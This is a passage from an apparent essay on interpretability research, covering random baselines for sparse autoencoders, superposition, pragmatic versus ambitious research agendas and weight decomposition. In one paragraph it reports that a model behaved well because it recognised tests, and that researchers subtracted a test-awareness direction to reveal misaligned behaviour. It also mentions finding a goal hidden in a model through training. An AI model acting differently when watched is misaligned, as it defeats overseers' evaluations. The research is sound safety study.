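|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary's latents were also almost as easy to interpret as the trained dictionary's. A language model described each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen dictionary and 90% for the trained one.

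Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the random baselines match trained dictionaries, which is somewhat too strong. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained dictionary at probing but falls far behind at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In 30 comparisons covering two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries also explained significantly more variance than the baselines every time, probed significantly better in 21 and edited significantly better in 20. If there were no difference, chance would produce about one or two significant results out of 30 on each measure.

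The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $W$ a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training may move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,W,$$

which still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to $r$. Its similarity to the feature is now 0.6, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction. This is true, but a latent can point well towards a feature without reaching it. Pushing an activation along $d$ would add a good deal of $W$ and a random part that barely overlaps with anything else, which might explain why the soft-frozen dictionary edits so well. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about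 0.31, and the editing score then fell only to 0.68.

The frozen decoder is a cleaner test because its directions are not trained. It explained much less of the variance and worked much worse for editing, so training the directions matters for both. But its best single latents scored almost as well in probing as trained ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a concept by luck, so a good probing score is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the concept.

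In the other two layers, the trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the editing test. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. The near parity with the baselines therefore shows mainly that none of the dictionaries worked in those layers.

Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not the dictionaries themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside every new kind of autoencoder. Each of their models took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so researchers had enough computing power to run such checks before building much larger dictionaries.

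### Does a bad dictionary count against superposition?

Defenders of the 2022 theory can point out that a dictionary method's failure to find features doesn't refute superposition. The synthetic experiment used data built with 32 features per dimension, and three of the four autoencoders still failed to find them. Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder also went wrong on features that were perpendicular. A dictionary can therefore fail whether or not a layer is in superposition.

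But this reply also weakens the defenders' best evidence, which is that dictionaries succeeded. Elhage and colleagues' theory implied that a search for sparse directions would find interpretable ones, and a year later such a search found them in a layer where most neurons were hard to interpret. How much this supports the theory depends on how likely the same success would have been if the theory were false. Suppose the chance of finding interpretable directions was 90% if the theory is true. If the chance was only 30% otherwise, finding them triples the odds in favour of the theory. If it was 80% otherwise, the odds rise by only an eighth.

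The random baselines raise the second figure. A dictionary that learns its directions only partly, or not at all, can still score well on tests that researchers had treated as signs of real features. The activations themselves must therefore contain a lot of interpretable structure. This fits the weak linear representation hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

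Another defence, which even the critics accept, is that dictionaries help researchers find concepts nobody had named. Nanda credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. He also credits them with helping researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model through training, when the searchers did not know what the goal was. Nanda still thinks that building a dataset is better once there is a clear thing to study.

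It is hard to blame the 2022 paper for the commitment, because Elhage and colleagues warned against settling on a definition of "feature" too early, proposed approaches that did not involve a dictionary, and listed the drawbacks of the one that did. Researchers then settled much of what the paper had left open through their choice of tool. A standard sparse autoencoder treats a feature as a single direction with a strength that is never negative and usually zero, so researchers who used one adopted that definition in practice, whether or not they accepted it in theory.

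### Pragmatic and ambitious plans

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Nanda recommends dropping near-complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. He says every project should have a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress, and that researchers should try the simplest methods on it first.

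His main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without undoing superposition, and sparse autoencoders were no better than a simpler method at finding the direction.

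Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of networks. He thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He also thinks the ambitious programme can measure its progress, since every existing method currently scores zero on its strictest tests. To show progress, he compares his team's work with a 2022 explanation of how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. That explanation used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

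The comparison is not quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models with sparse weights instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and to learn from it how to understand larger ones.

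One reply to Gao is that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could change the answer. Elhage and colleagues' hope of proving that a model never does something faces the same problem. If the ambitious programme aims only for more robust answers, it becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

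*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the opposite worry about Nanda's plan. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that only look at a model's outputs, but proxy tasks compare the two directly. The work that survives is then the work that wins on the task, which may not be the work that produces understanding. This is a reasonable objection to dropping dictionaries because they lose to probes. But it doesn't account for the random baseline results, because Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries had learned real features, not whether they were useful.

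### The road not taken

Nobody can test whether the field would have made more progress since 2022 if it had divided its effort differently. A sceptical commenter on Nanda's post called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and had published criticisms of interpretability before the turn against dictionary methods. But someone could expect the field to disappoint without knowing which of its other projects would have done better.

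Weight decomposition is the best candidate for an alternative to dictionary methods. Sharkey argues that it could, in theory, resolve most of the anomalies seen with dictionaries, including splitting. It defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so the mechanism determines how many dimensions the feature has. Bushnaq and colleagues' later results on a small language model support part of his argument, especially on splitting.

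This doesn't mean researchers could have had these results in 2023. Sharkey's list of anomalies includes splitting, absorption and the arrangement of latents in circles, all of which researchers learned about by training dictionaries. Weight decomposition now satisfies some requirements that came directly from those failures. But the problem of defining a feature was already clear in 2022, and a few people could have worked on mechanisms from the start.

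The argument that the field neglected sparse weights is stronger. Gao's results suggest that sparse weights work much better than sparse activations, at least for selected behaviours in models trained for the purpose. But Anthropic's disappointing results with sparse activations in 2023 had made it easy to conclude that changing the network would not work. However, researchers have not explained a large commercial model with either sparse weights or weight decomposition, whereas they had begun to do so with dictionaries by 2024.

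Effort can also become concentrated again in another approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Nanda himself thinks some of the field should keep doing open-ended basic research, though his team disagrees about how much. One commenter on Gao's essay welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind now pursuing different approaches, which would also have been useful in 2023.
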